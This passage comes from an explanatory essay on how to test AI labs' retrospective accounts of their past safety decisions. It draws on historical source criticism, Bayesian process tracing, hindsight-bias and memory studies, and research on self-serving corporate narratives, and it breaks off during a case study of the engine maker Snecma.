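# How reliable are AI labs' own accounts of their past safety decisions?

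## What a company's account of a past decision claims, and how it can be tested

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, regularly describe what they did about safety in the past to argue for a policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had made many mistakes but that its "track record validates the overall strategy". He then proposed new laws for the industry.

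A *retrospective account* is a description of a past decision that someone gives after learning how it turned out. A *contemporaneous record* is a document, message or recording that people made when they took the decision, such as the minutes of a launch meeting or an email with test results sent the day before a release. The same event can appear in both. In his essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.) He published the essay soon after the decision, before anyone could know what the delay would achieve. If Anthropic cites the delay in 2029 as proof that voluntary restraint works, that will be a retrospective account.

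Outsiders need a way to test such accounts because the people who know most about a lab's decisions work there or used to, and most of the records are on the lab's own servers.

### Four claims in one account

An account of a past decision can contain four separate claims: what the company did, why it did it, what would have happened otherwise, and what lessons follow from it. Anthropic (2026) made all four in a post announcing the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy is a *safety framework*, a lab's published statement of which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold.

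The easiest claim to check is what the company did. Anthropic wrote that in May 2025 it activated "ASL-3" safeguards, stricter protections meant mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. Activating safeguards leaves evidence in logs and in the documents a lab publishes with a model, and users can see when filters block their requests. Because many people could observe the change, a company that gave a false date would run a high risk of being caught.

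Reasons are harder to establish, because several people are usually involved in a company decision and they may not share a reason. Anthropic wrote that it developed better classifiers (programs that screen what goes into and comes out of a model) to comply with its own ASL-3 standard. But one executive might have backed the classifiers because the policy required them, and another because a bioweapons scandal would ruin the business. An outsider can learn from records made at the time which reasons colleagues gave each other. Those may not be the reasons that motivated them, but such records are still much better evidence than a reason first written down two years later.

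Anthropic also credited its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. This is a claim about what would have happened without Anthropic's policy, and there is no record of that. The order of events fits the claim, but it would fit equally well if the other two labs had already begun drafting, or if all three were responding to the same pressure from governments. Internal OpenAI drafts dated before September 2023, when Anthropic wrote its first policy, would help a good deal in testing the claim. *Historiographic Reasoning* (Tucker, 2025) treats what-if reasoning about the past as a matter of probability given the evidence. But such evidence rarely exists, and people usually fill the gap with assumptions.

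Amodei, for example, called the six-week delay "very substantial", arguing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Both could be right, because Amodei was judging a company's place in the race and the forecasters were estimating when danger arrives. Each judgement depends on assumptions about what rival companies will do, which Anthropic's files could not settle.

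A company's account may also draw a lesson from the decision. Anthropic concluded that one company alone might be unable to put in place some of the safeguards its old policy would have required at higher levels, and it separated what it would do regardless of others from what it recommended to the whole industry. Records can test a lesson only indirectly, by showing whether the facts behind it are right. If they are wrong, the lesson loses its support. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* draws on the company's handling of the early model GPT-2 to argue for releasing systems gradually, so it matters that a former policy head, as Fortune (2025) reported, accuses OpenAI of rewriting that history. Even if the facts are right, someone still has to show that the episode resembles the cases to which the company wants to apply the lesson. Anthropic was careful on this point, writing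 that it had managed the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost but that this might not hold for higher levels.

A reader who confirms the date in May 2025 has verified only the date, but may feel that they have verified the whole post.

### Forgetting, reinterpretation, omission and lying

A false or misleading account can come about in several ways, and most of them require no dishonesty.

A research head who recalls that a biosecurity test finished before a launch, when it finished the week after, may simply have forgotten the order of events.

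Reinterpretation is subtler, because people may remember the events well but change what they meant. Suppose a lab holds back a model because it costs too much to run, and during the wait its testers find a dangerous flaw. A year later, the staff may sincerely describe the delay as a safety measure because it gave the testers time to find the flaw. Working out what one's actions meant after taking them, in light of what followed, is called *retrospective sensemaking*. *Hindsight bias*, the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was, adds to this by making the discovery look like something the lab expected. Groups also reinterpret their past. *Rethinking history and memory in organization studies* (Decker, Hassard and Rowlinson, 2020), a review of how researchers study the past of organisations, describes collective memory as malleable, with present-day concerns changing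 how a group represents its past.

An account can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. For example, a company might list the two launches it delayed and leave out the three it hurried. The omission may not be deliberate. In induction talks, interviews and blog posts, staff tend to repeat the stories that suit the organisation and stop telling the others. *Motivated institutional memory* is this tendency to keep and repeat the parts of the past that serve present interests.

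Lying is different in kind: the speaker believes the statement false and makes it anyway, in order to mislead.

A false statement such as "we delayed the model for safety reasons" could come from a faulty memory, a reinterpretation or a lie, and nobody can tell which from the statement alone. A confident tone and plentiful detail don't help, because liars and sincerely mistaken people can both supply them. Evidence about what the speaker knew at the time does help. If an executive received a memo giving running costs as the reason for the delay a week before telling a newspaper it was for safety, forgetting becomes an unlikely explanation. Company statements are harder to judge because the person who drafts one often took no part in the decision. A communications officer who faithfully writes up what three colleagues remember can publish something false without anybody having lied.

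The distinction between forgetting and deception often makes no difference to someone deciding whether to accept the policy argument, because a lesson drawn from a false story is unsupported either way. But it matters a great deal for blame, and also for the remedy. Better record-keeping addresses forgetting but does much less about deliberate deception, which the prospect of testifying under oath is more likely to deter.

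### Rules for weighing a source

Historians have long worked with incomplete records and witnesses who have a stake in the events they describe. They test these sources through *source criticism*, checking when a source was made, who made it, what interest they had, and whether independent sources confirm it.

The first test of an account is how close to the decision it was written, because someone writing before the outcome cannot bend the story to fit it. Decker and colleagues discuss a study of secrecy at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, that relied mainly on the archive and used later interviews to add colour. They note that researchers working this way give the most credit to the routine documents closest in time to the events.

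"Routine" matters here as much as "closest". Decker and colleagues distinguish documents that an organisation produces in its normal work, usually for immediate internal use, from narratives addressed to a wider audience. Amodei's announcement of the training delay was early, but it is a narrative, since he wrote it for the public and in support of a legislative proposal. An entry in an engineering schedule reading "blocked until the security work is finished" would be stronger evidence of the reason for the delay, because its author would have been organising the week's work, not trying to persuade anyone. An early date is a reason to trust a document more, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, even in internal files. Some of the researchers whom Decker and colleagues review turned to interviews because archives are often sparse and untrustworthy, and employees of a company that expects lawsuits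 may write memos with a future judge in mind.

Sources that agree count separately only if they are independent. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), a news report, takes the training delay and its explanation from Amodei's essay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a forum post, does the same and reproduces the passage. The three therefore count as one source on why Anthropic waited. An engineer who described the schedule from their own knowledge would be a second. Independent witnesses usually differ on some details because people notice different things, so two former employees who agree on the main fact but disagree about who was in the room are more convincing than two who use the same phrases in the same order.

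Another test is to ask what the speaker hoped to gain. A statement that serves the speaker's interests may still be true, but it is weak evidence because the speaker would probably have made it either way. People rightly give more credit to admissions that hurt the speaker, but they first need to know what the speaker was trying to achieve. Anthropic conceded that it had found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". This may well be true, but it was also one of Anthropic's main reasons for changing the policy, so it supported the company's argument and deserves no extra credit as an admission. Outside assessors can share the general worry without doubting anyone's honesty. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research centre GovAI welcomed the company's new public risk reports and roadmap but noted that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". Critics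 have interests too. A former employee's reputation, for example, may be tied to the policy that the company dropped.

A document's *provenance* is the known history of who made it, who kept it, and whether anyone altered it. *Source Criticism*, a Utrecht University guide to historical research, describes checking provenance as establishing whether the purported author, date and place of origin are accurate. For AI labs, the difficult cases are mostly digital. A company can edit a web page without notice, so anyone who cites one should keep a dated copy. For example, thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a passage of OpenAI's safety page in wording that differs from a later version. Checking leaked files also means asking who selected them, since ten genuine emails out of ten thousand can give a false picture.

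In *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, Eva and Hartmann (2017) use probability theory to show that the absence of an argument for a claim can, under certain conditions, be a good argument against it. A missing memo is good evidence against a company's account only if people there normally put such decisions in writing, the files survived, and the search reached the place where the memo would be. If a lab's leaders settled the matter by phone, or if its chat system deleted messages after thirty days, finding nothing means very little. A company's silence is also hard to interpret. Madsen and Yousefi, two psychologists who model when silence is informative, suggest that it often reflects a hidden conflict among a source's motives. A lab that refuses to discuss a delay may be hiding an embarrassing reason, or it may be following legal advice or protecting a security measure that works.

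### An example with numbers

How much should each kind of evidence move a reasonable person? Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, set out a way of answering this for single historical cases. The method compares how probable the evidence would be under each of two rival explanations, and it multiplies the odds between them accordingly:

$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(N \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid N)}$$

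Here $S$ is the hypothesis that a company delayed a model for safety, $N$ is the hypothesis that it did so for some other reason, and $E$ is a piece of evidence. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio near 1 means the evidence hardly favors either hypothesis.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates for any real lab. An imaginary company says that a delay was for safety. Before hearing this, a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that safety was the reason. The company would give that reason with probability 0.95 if it were true, and with probability 0.60 if it were false, because safety is a flattering reason. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, so the company's statement raises the reader's estimate only to about 61%.

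If 1,000 of 2,000 such delays were for safety, and the company gave the safety explanation for 950 of those and 600 of the others, the explanation would be right in 950 of the 1,550 cases where it was given.

Suppose somebody then searches the files for a memo from the time that gives safety as the reason. The chance of finding one is 0.50 if the explanation is true and 0.05 if it is false. Finding a memo multiplies the odds by ten and raises the probability that the explanation is true to about 94% (475 cases out of 505). If a full search finds no memo, the odds fall by roughly half and the probability drops to about 45% (475 out of 1,045). That is below the starting point, so the failed search more than cancels the effect of the company's statement. The safety explanation is still nearly as likely as not, because half of the genuine safety delays in this example produced no memo.

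Readers with different starting points would end up here:

| Belief before any evidence | After the company's statement | Statement, and a memo found | Statement, and a full search finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 80% | 17% |
| 50% | 61% | 94% | 45% |
| 80% | 86% | 98% | 77% |

The memo brings the sceptic and the believer much closer together. The statement barely does.

The results in the last column depend heavily on the search being full. If the searchers could reach only half of the places where a memo might be, finding nothing would lower the middle reader's belief from 61% to about 55%, instead of 45%. The same numbers also show the effect of the company's interest in citing safety. If the company had not given safety as the reason, the middle reader's belief would have fallen from 50% to about 11%, because a company with a genuine safety reason would almost always have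 mentioned it.

The calculation assumes that, for someone who already knew whether the delay was for safety, hearing the company's statement would not change the probability of finding a memo. This assumption could easily be false, because an executive who planned to give the safety explanation in public might also have had a memo written to support it. Fairfield and Charman stress that each new piece of evidence has to be weighed in light of the evidence already counted. If the probability of finding a supporting memo when the company's public explanation is false is 0.25 instead of 0.05, finding one raises belief that the delay was for safety to 76% instead of 94%.

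Another weakness is the phrase "some other reason". Fairfield and Charman advise against testing a hypothesis against its bare negation. In their example of a murder case, a suspect's glove at the scene is strong evidence if the only other candidate is a stranger, but weak if the other candidate is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it. They also suggest dividing mixed motives into grades, from predominantly one motive to predominantly the other. Testing real accounts requires such grades. Amodei, for example, wrote that Anthropic delayed training "primarily" for security and alignment, which leaves room for lesser reasons. If the rival explanation for the imaginary company's decision were "some concern about safety, but mostly a shortage of chips", a memo about safety would be fairly likely under the rival too, say 0.40, and finding it would raise belief from 61% to only about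 66%.

The inputs are guesses, and Fairfield and Charman caution that putting numbers on qualitative evidence is substantially arbitrary. Stating the numbers is still useful because people who judge such accounts already make these guesses without saying so. *A Seminal Achievement* (Bennett, 2022), a review of the same two researchers' later book, passes on a colleague's remark that the method makes transparent the judgements researchers had to make anyway. Two people who disagree about a lab's explanation can find out whether they differ over its honesty (the 0.60) or its record-keeping (the 0.50). They can also work out which document to ask for next. If the rival explanation is a chip shortage, another safety memo would add little, and the chips' delivery schedule and the date training finally began would be more useful.

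## Studies that measure how accurately people recall their own decisions

People can misdescribe their own past decisions without meaning to mislead. To measure how often this happens, a researcher needs two answers from the same person, one recorded at the time and one given later, and the earlier answer must be accurate enough to check the later one against. Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, collected such pairs from chief executives, so the study is fairly close to the case of an AI lab.

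### Chief executives on their old strategies

In Golden's study, chief executives reported their firms' current strategies, and two years later they reported what those strategies had been. Of the later accounts, 58% disagreed with the earlier reports. Golden describes the earlier reports as validated, meaning that there was some separate reason to think they were right.

That is a high rate of disagreement after only two years about something as major as a firm's strategy, which a chief executive works with all the time. Golden also found that the errors appeared to be systematic rather than random. Golden offered two possible causes, faulty memory and attempts to cast past behaviour in a good light, but the disagreement rate doesn't distinguish between them.

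Another possibility is that the questions were at fault. Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, re-examined Golden's study and concluded that the situation was "not so dire". They argued that researchers can use retrospective reports if the measure is reliable (it gives the same answer when nothing has changed) and valid (it measures what it is meant to).

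An unreliable questionnaire can lead an executive to give different answers on different occasions, even if they remember the past perfectly. In an invented example, a form describes four strategies and asks executives to tick the one closest to their firm's. Few firms fit any description exactly, so each time executives fill in the form, they have a 70% chance of ticking the best-fitting description and a 10% chance of ticking each of the other three. Two answers from the same executive agree if both are the best fit (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or if both are the same wrong box (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.03). The two answers therefore agree 52% of the time and disagree 48% of the time.

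In general, if $p$ is the chance of ticking the best-fitting box, the share of pairs that disagree is

$$D = 1 - p^2 - \frac{(1-p)^2}{3}$$

| Chance of ticking the best-fitting box | Pairs that disagree | Pairs that disagree if every earlier answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | 10% |
| 80% | 35% | 20% |
| 70% | 48% | 30% |
| 60% | 59% | 40% |

A form that records the right answer 60% of the time would therefore produce roughly Golden's result even if nobody misremembered anything. But Golden had validated the earlier reports. If those were all correct, only the later answer can be wrong, so the form would have to record a wrong answer 58% of the time to produce 58% disagreement, as the last column shows, and few researchers would use a form that bad. Systematic errors are also evidence against pure noise, but they aren't decisive, because random errors can look systematic when firms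 at one end of a scale can only move towards the middle.

A researcher could measure how much of the disagreement comes from the form itself by asking executives about their *current* strategy twice, a week apart. If 48% of the pairs of answers disagreed after a week, and 58% disagreed after two years, the longer gap would have added only ten percentage points.

Golden replied in *Further remarks on retrospective accounts in organizational and strategic management research* (Golden, 1997) that Miller and colleagues had not fully represented important aspects of the research and had compared it inappropriately with other studies. Golden also doubted that the 1992 result had discouraged researchers from using retrospective accounts, and suggested that they had perhaps just become more careful with them.

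The 58% figure probably overstates how often executives' memories fail, since some of it likely comes from the measure. But Miller and colleagues defended retrospective reports only on the condition that they are reliable, writing that they should "neither be rejected nor used indiscriminately". Their defence does not cover company blog posts or podcast interviews, because these are not based on a tested questionnaire.

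### Remembering what one expected

Golden's executives had to recall what their firms were doing. Accounts of safety decisions often depend on what people expected, which is harder to recall. For example, someone may have to remember how dangerous a model seemed before its release, or how likely it seemed that testers would find a flaw. Psychologists have studied errors in this kind of memory, known as hindsight bias, since the 1970s.

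*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the first experiments. Fischhoff gave students a 150-word description of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked how probable each of four outcomes had been. Some students read only the description, while others also read a sentence saying how the event had ended. Different groups were given different endings, so most of these students read a false one.

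Students who weren't told how the conflict ended gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. False endings also raised estimates. Students told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome an average probability of 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among students who weren't told an ending. In all 24 such comparisons, which covered four events, telling students that an outcome had happened raised the probability they gave it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

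The ending also changed which facts seemed important to the students. The description included a sentence saying that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. This effect may matter more for accounts of safety decisions than the effect on probabilities. A lab's research head who is asked why the company delayed a model may first recall the facts that later events made important, which are not necessarily the ones that led to the delay.

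Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. This barely reduced the average rise, which was still 9.2 points. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how fellow students who had not seen the ending had answered, and they overestimated by a similar amount, 8.7 points. That last result applies to a lab's critics as well as its executives, because an outsider who says the company must have seen a problem coming is making the same kind of guess about someone else's state of mind.

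In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) tested people's memory of their own predictions. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, they asked students in Israel to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each visit, such as a meeting with Mao in China. After each trip, they unexpectedly asked the students to write down the same probabilities again, or, if they could not remember them, the figures they would have given at the time. Finally, the students marked which events they thought had happened. The students had no part in the events they were judging.

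About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, though with groups of this size the difference is borderline significant. Based on the lines Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to their data, a student who had given an event a 40% chance would remember giving it about 69% if they thought it had happened, and about 32% if they thought it had not.

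Some of that gap may come from forgetting. Even without hindsight bias, a student who has forgotten the original answer and has to guess it will tend to give a high probability to the kind of event that usually happens. Fischhoff's first experiment avoids this problem because it randomly assigned the ending each student read. The two studies support each other, since the recall study used real predictions and Fischhoff's first experiment had proper controls.

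The result for events that did *not* happen was much weaker. Only 57% of the students tended to remember giving these events lower probabilities than they actually had, which could easily be chance. This is often the relevant case for AI labs, because many releases are not followed by a disaster. Suppose an executive privately gave a model a 20% chance of helping someone carry out a serious attack, and no attack followed. Going by the fitted line, the executive would still remember about 20%. An account that plays down the original worry would need another explanation, such as a wish to look right.

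Fischhoff and Beyth also found that students forgot how often they had been surprised. The students later judged that 10% of the events they had given no chance had in fact happened. But when they recalled their predictions, they remembered ruling out almost nothing that went on to happen. A lab whose staff forget how often test results surprised them will be too confident in its next forecast.

### How well hindsight bias has held up

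Roese and Vohs (2012) report in *Hindsight Bias* that more than 800 papers had dealt with the bias by 2012. They divide it into three beliefs that people often confuse: "I said it would happen", "It had to happen" and "I knew it would happen". Only the first is a claim about memory that a researcher can check against an earlier answer.

*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found an effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which is close to the earlier figure when both are converted to the same scale. An effect of 0.39 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't, though many individuals are unaffected. The 2004 analysis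 also found smaller effects for real events and case histories than for the almanac questions, such as distances between cities, that many laboratory studies use.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have given mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, ran a very close replication with 890 people and found the bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives the average effect as 0.60 standard deviations, larger than either pooled estimate. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in a preregistered study also titled *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. They did find an effect of 0.12 when they combined all their comparisons in an exploratory analysis.

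FORRT lists a second failed replication, by Pinto in 2024. Like Seda and colleagues, Pinto looks for a link with symptoms of depression and reports the main result in nearly the same words, so the two may well describe the same data. The bias almost certainly exists, given one large successful replication, one or two failed ones and a long record of other experiments, but it may not appear at full strength in every group of people.

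The wording of the question also seems to matter. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who first judged an outcome's likelihood in hindsight put it at 58.85% on average. When the researchers then asked the same people for a judgement in foresight, the average fell to 49.22%, a drop about as large as the usual bias. This is hard to reconcile with Fischhoff's finding that people could not ignore the outcome. People asked "how likely was it?" may sometimes say how likely it looks now, and may do better if someone makes the distinction clear.

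People can also misremember what they expected even when they admit that the outcome surprised them. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports that participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable after learning them, but still remembered their expectations as closer to those outcomes than they had been. So an executive who says "we never saw it coming" may still misremember what the company expected.

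### Recall of events, checked against a record

People do much better when they have to say what happened. Diamond, Armson and Levine (2020), in *The Truth Is Out There*, asked people to recall real experiences that the researchers knew step by step. One was a half-hour audio-guided tour of the art at Baycrest, a hospital, and the other was a scripted procedure for fitting staff with respiratory masks. Participants freely described the experience in as much detail as they could, and between 93% and 95% of the details that could be verified were correct.

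This held for old memories as well as new ones. Participants described the tour two days after it happened and the mask fitting between a month and three years afterward, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Memories of Past Events Retain Remarkable Fidelity as We Age*. Psychologists who study memory had expected much lower accuracy. After 68 of them read a description of the methods, their median prediction was that only 40% of the details would be accurate, according to *The Surprising Accuracy of Memory* (Neuroskeptic, 2020).

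The amount people recalled declined with time, and even at best they recalled only about a quarter of the experience. For example, someone who lived through an event with 200 checkable details might recall 50 of them, get 47 right and leave out 150. Nearly everything in such an account is true, but a listener can't know what the other 150 details were.

Golden's 58% is the share of whole accounts that disagreed with an earlier answer, while the 5% to 7% error rate from Diamond's team is the share of details that were wrong. However, Diamond reports in TheScienceBreaker's *How accurate is our memory?* that 76% of participants in the newer study made at least one error. A strategy also summarizes many facts, so someone can remember most of them and still describe the strategy differently two years later.

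Diamond adds that the study tested memory under fairly clean conditions, in which participants heard no misinformation or leading questions and had no similar events to confuse with this one. Staff at a lab that holds a launch meeting every week, by contrast, have dozens of similar events to mix up. The art tour also had no outcome that could distort participants' memory of it. Outcomes can change how people remember details, as in an experiment by Carli that Roese and Vohs describe. People read about a romantic encounter, which in one version ended in rape. A week later, those who had read that version misremembered earlier details in ways that fitted the ending.

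### Getting better answers from managers

Before Golden's study, the management researchers Huber and Power (1985) reviewed the common sources of error in senior managers' accounts of the past. Their paper, *Retrospective reports of strategic‐level managers*, also offered guidelines for reducing those errors. They wrote for academics and corporate staff who study strategic decisions, and for the managers who answer their questions.

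The experiments suggest similar rules, which would also apply to interviews recorded for an archive. An interviewer should ask soon after the decision, because people lose detail with time and their memory of what they expected may drift further from what they actually expected. Starting with an open request, such as "tell me what happened that week", is also safer than asking "how worried were you about bioweapons?", which suggests a reason the manager might not have thought of otherwise.

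Finding out what people expected requires a separate question that clearly refers to the past, such as "on the morning of the decision, what odds would you have given?" Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct their earlier perspective might. Roese and Vohs think that having people explain how things might have turned out differently can help. The evidence for any such remedy is thin, since Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies.

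An easier method would be for people at a lab to each record their estimates before a release, such as how likely they think serious misuse is. Nobody would then need to rely on their memories of those estimates. Fischhoff and Beyth could detect the errors in their students' memories only because they had kept the students' original answers.

### A lab executive, years later

Suppose that in 2029 a journalist asks Amodei about Anthropic's six-week training delay. The recall studies suggest he would probably be right about the main events, such as the move from November to January, particularly if the delay still stands out from other schedule changes. There is more reason to doubt his account of how much good Anthropic expected the delay to do, or of which reason mattered most. If thieves steal a rival's model in 2028, he may come to see security as the obvious main reason, well ahead of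 alignment, and sincerely say so.

None of these studies tested people whose public position depended on the answer. The students who made predictions about Nixon had nothing to lose by admitting a bad one, and nobody's career depended on the art tour. Golden's chief executives had more reason to care how their past looked, but they were answering a researcher's questions about strategy rather than defending a claim they had already made to regulators, investors and the press.

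It is unclear whether such pressure would make recall more or less accurate. Roese and Vohs list the wish to avoid blame among the causes of hindsight bias, which suggests larger errors. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham thought the bias probably came mainly from how people process information rather than from their motives, in which case high stakes might add little to it. Unlike a student in a classroom, an executive can also check old emails before answering, and lawyers will insist on this if the answer matters enough.

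Another difference is that most participants in these studies gave their accounts only once or twice, to strangers, whereas an executive may have told the story of a decision dozens of times to new staff and reporters. By then, colleagues will have heard the story and begun to repeat it. The experiments did not measure the error rate of accounts retold in this way.

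## Field studies of how organisations retell their past

Most employees who can explain one of their company's old decisions had no part in making it. They learned the explanation from a colleague, a handbook or a talk, so it can be wrong even if everyone involved remembers perfectly. Researchers who study this have mostly used company documents, such as letters to shareholders and staff newsletters.

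### How a story forms after the event

The organisational psychologist Karl Weick developed the idea of retrospective sensemaking from the late 1960s onwards. In *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing* (2020), he looks back on that work and calls the resulting stories "plausible images that rationalize what people are doing". In Weick's sequence, people have a confusing experience, form hunches about it, put the hunches into words and act on the words. Their actions then change the situation they have to understand next.

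Suppose a lab drops a planned voice-cloning feature because the two engineers building it have quit. Eight months later, criminals use a rival's voice tool to defraud pensioners. A manager preparing a talk for new staff remembers an email about the cancelled feature in which a lawyer mentioned impersonation. A dozen other emails were about recruitment, but no later event has made those interesting. The manager tells the new staff that the lab dropped the feature because of the fraud risk. The company then acts on this story by appointing someone to oversee voice safety and citing the cancelled feature as a precedent in its next policy.

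By this point the story is partly true, because the lab does treat voice cloning as a danger and has a job title, a budget and a policy to prove it. But all three date from after the decision, so they are evidence only of what the lab later came to believe.

Nobody in this example lied. The lawyer's email was real, the talk was on Thursday, and tracking down the two engineers would have taken a week. A plausible story is good enough for training staff or agreeing on what to do next, and people rarely find out if it is inaccurate. Weick also thinks people prefer explanations that disturb their existing beliefs as little as possible. He still quotes a line from 1969 that "past deeds are made to appear sensible to the actor himself" and to the people the actor feels accountable to. For an AI lab, those people include investors and regulators.

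Sometimes there was no decision to remember. Weick cites Scott Snook's study of two American fighter pilots who shot down two friendly helicopters over Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Snook came to think he should ask how the pilots had understood what was in front of them, rather than why they decided to fire. Similarly, if a model's launch date had been in the calendar for months and nobody objected, staff who explain why the lab "decided" to release it that day are probably working out a reason for the first time.

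Starbuck (1983), in *Organizations as Action Generators*, goes further than Weick, arguing that organisations act without reflection most of the time and then create the problems and opportunities that justify what they did. Weick and Starbuck both offer theories about how stories form, but neither estimates how often the stories are false, so the manager in the example could have remembered the right email.

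### Counting explanations in letters to shareholders

*Determinants and consequences of attribution statements on corporate financial performance outcomes* (Meier, 2012) reviews about three decades of studies in which researchers counted the reasons that firms gave for their results in company letters.

One of the earliest studies, *Attributions in the Board Room* (Bettman and Weitz, 1983), examined 181 letters to shareholders from American firms in four industries, covering 1972, a good year for the economy, and 1974, a bad one. Firms tended to attribute good results to lasting internal causes they could control, and bad results to temporary external causes they could not. This self-serving pattern was stronger in the bad year. *Self‐Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports* (Tsang, 2002) found the same general pattern in 208 reports from Singapore, and other researchers have found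 it in Britain, Brazil and Japan.

In *The justification of organizational performance*, Staw, MacKechnie and Puffer (1983) compared letters from 49 extremely successful and 32 extremely unsuccessful American companies in 1977. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they explained their results. In both, the more a letter flattered the company, the more the company's share price rose in the month after publication. Investors may have believed the flattery, or managers may have written more confidently when they had good reason to expect a rise.

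These explanations could be accurate. In an invented example, a firm has a good year only when its plans and the market are both good. Its plans are good 80% of the time and the market is good 50% of the time. Over 100 years, the firm has 40 good years and 60 bad ones. The market was bad in 50 of the bad years and the plans were bad in 20, including 10 years when both were bad. An honest manager who named every cause of the bad results would name 70 causes, of which 50, or 71%, would be outside the firm.

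The same manager would give the firm only half the credit for its good years, since each also needed a good market. In a study that Meier describes, Tessarolo and colleagues found that letters from 49 Brazilian companies attributed 83% of bad performance to outside causes and 90% of good performance to the companies themselves. Compared with the honest manager, these firms exaggerated their excuses a little and their achievements a lot. But the example may be too strict about achievements, because people don't usually list normal conditions, such as ice-free roads on a drive, as a cause of success.

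Some of the evidence fits the view that firms were reporting what they believed. In Bettman and Weitz's sample, metal-mining firms cited outside causes more than firms in the other industries did, for good results as well as bad. One would expect this from honest managers whose profits depend on world metal prices. Tsang concluded that the original American data did not clearly show whether the pattern comes from how managers process information or from an intent to impress, but that the Singapore data fitted the first explanation.

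Salancik and Meindl (1984) found contrary evidence in the letters of 18 American companies from 1961 to 1978. They compared firms with steady results to firms with erratic ones. They assumed that managers of the erratic firms had less real control, so accurate letters from them would have blamed outside events more often. Instead, these managers claimed more responsibility, for both good and bad results. When they did mention outside trouble, they also announced changes of executives, which suggested that someone was dealing with it. Salancik and Meindl read this as a strategy for appearing to be in control. That reading depends on their assumption about control, because if bad management caused the erratic results, the admissions were accurate.

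If Salancik and Meindl are right, a lab that writes "we got this wrong and have fixed it" is also telling readers that it is in control.

Studies of firms' later results have not settled the dispute. Salancik and Meindl found that erratic firms that took credit for good results did better afterwards, and that firms that accepted blame did worse. *Self-serving attributions, managerial cognition, and company performance* (Clapham and Schwenk, 1991) studied 20 electricity and gas companies and found the opposite on both points.

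I would put more weight on checking whether other firms had the same trouble, which an outsider can do for a single excuse. Kimbrough and Wang, whose study is also in Meier's review, examined 1,790 earnings announcements by 98 firms. When a firm blamed outside causes, investors punished it less severely if most of its industry was also reporting bad news. A lab that blames a late safety report on a chip shortage is easier to believe if its rivals were short of chips that quarter.

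### History as a business resource

Companies tell stories about their distant past as well as explaining the past year in annual letters. In a 2010 book chapter, Suddaby, Foster and Trank called this *rhetorical history* and argued that managers can use a firm's past to gain an advantage. A manager can present a new strategy as what the company has always done, or reject one as foreign to its traditions. Staff are as much an audience for these stories as customers are, and once they share a version of the past, they may defend it without being asked.

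The chapter sets out a theory, so it can't show how often managers do this or how far their versions depart from the facts. Decker and colleagues also object to its use of historians such as Eric Hobsbawm, who, they point out, wrote about invented traditions to expose them, not to recommend the practice. They add that research on rhetorical history studies how people construct a story in the present, whereas a historian would check the story against sources. The theory can therefore explain why a lab would want to tell a certain story, but a reader needs other evidence to tell whether it is true.

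### What a French engine maker left out

The most detailed evidence of motivated institutional memory comes from *Collective Memory Meets Organizational Identity* (Anteby and Molnár, 2012), a study of the French aircraft-engine maker Snecma. General de Gaulle's government created Snecma in 1945 from a firm that had worked too closely with the German occupiers, so the new company had to prove its patriotism. But France lacked the expertise to build the engines its military wanted, so the government hired 120 German and Austrian engineers and technicians, led by a former BMW engineer, Herman Oestrich. They developed Snecma's first successful jet engine, the ATAR. From the 1970s, Snecma's main civilian engine, the CFM56, was made jointly with the American company General Electric (GE), which supplied the most complex part.

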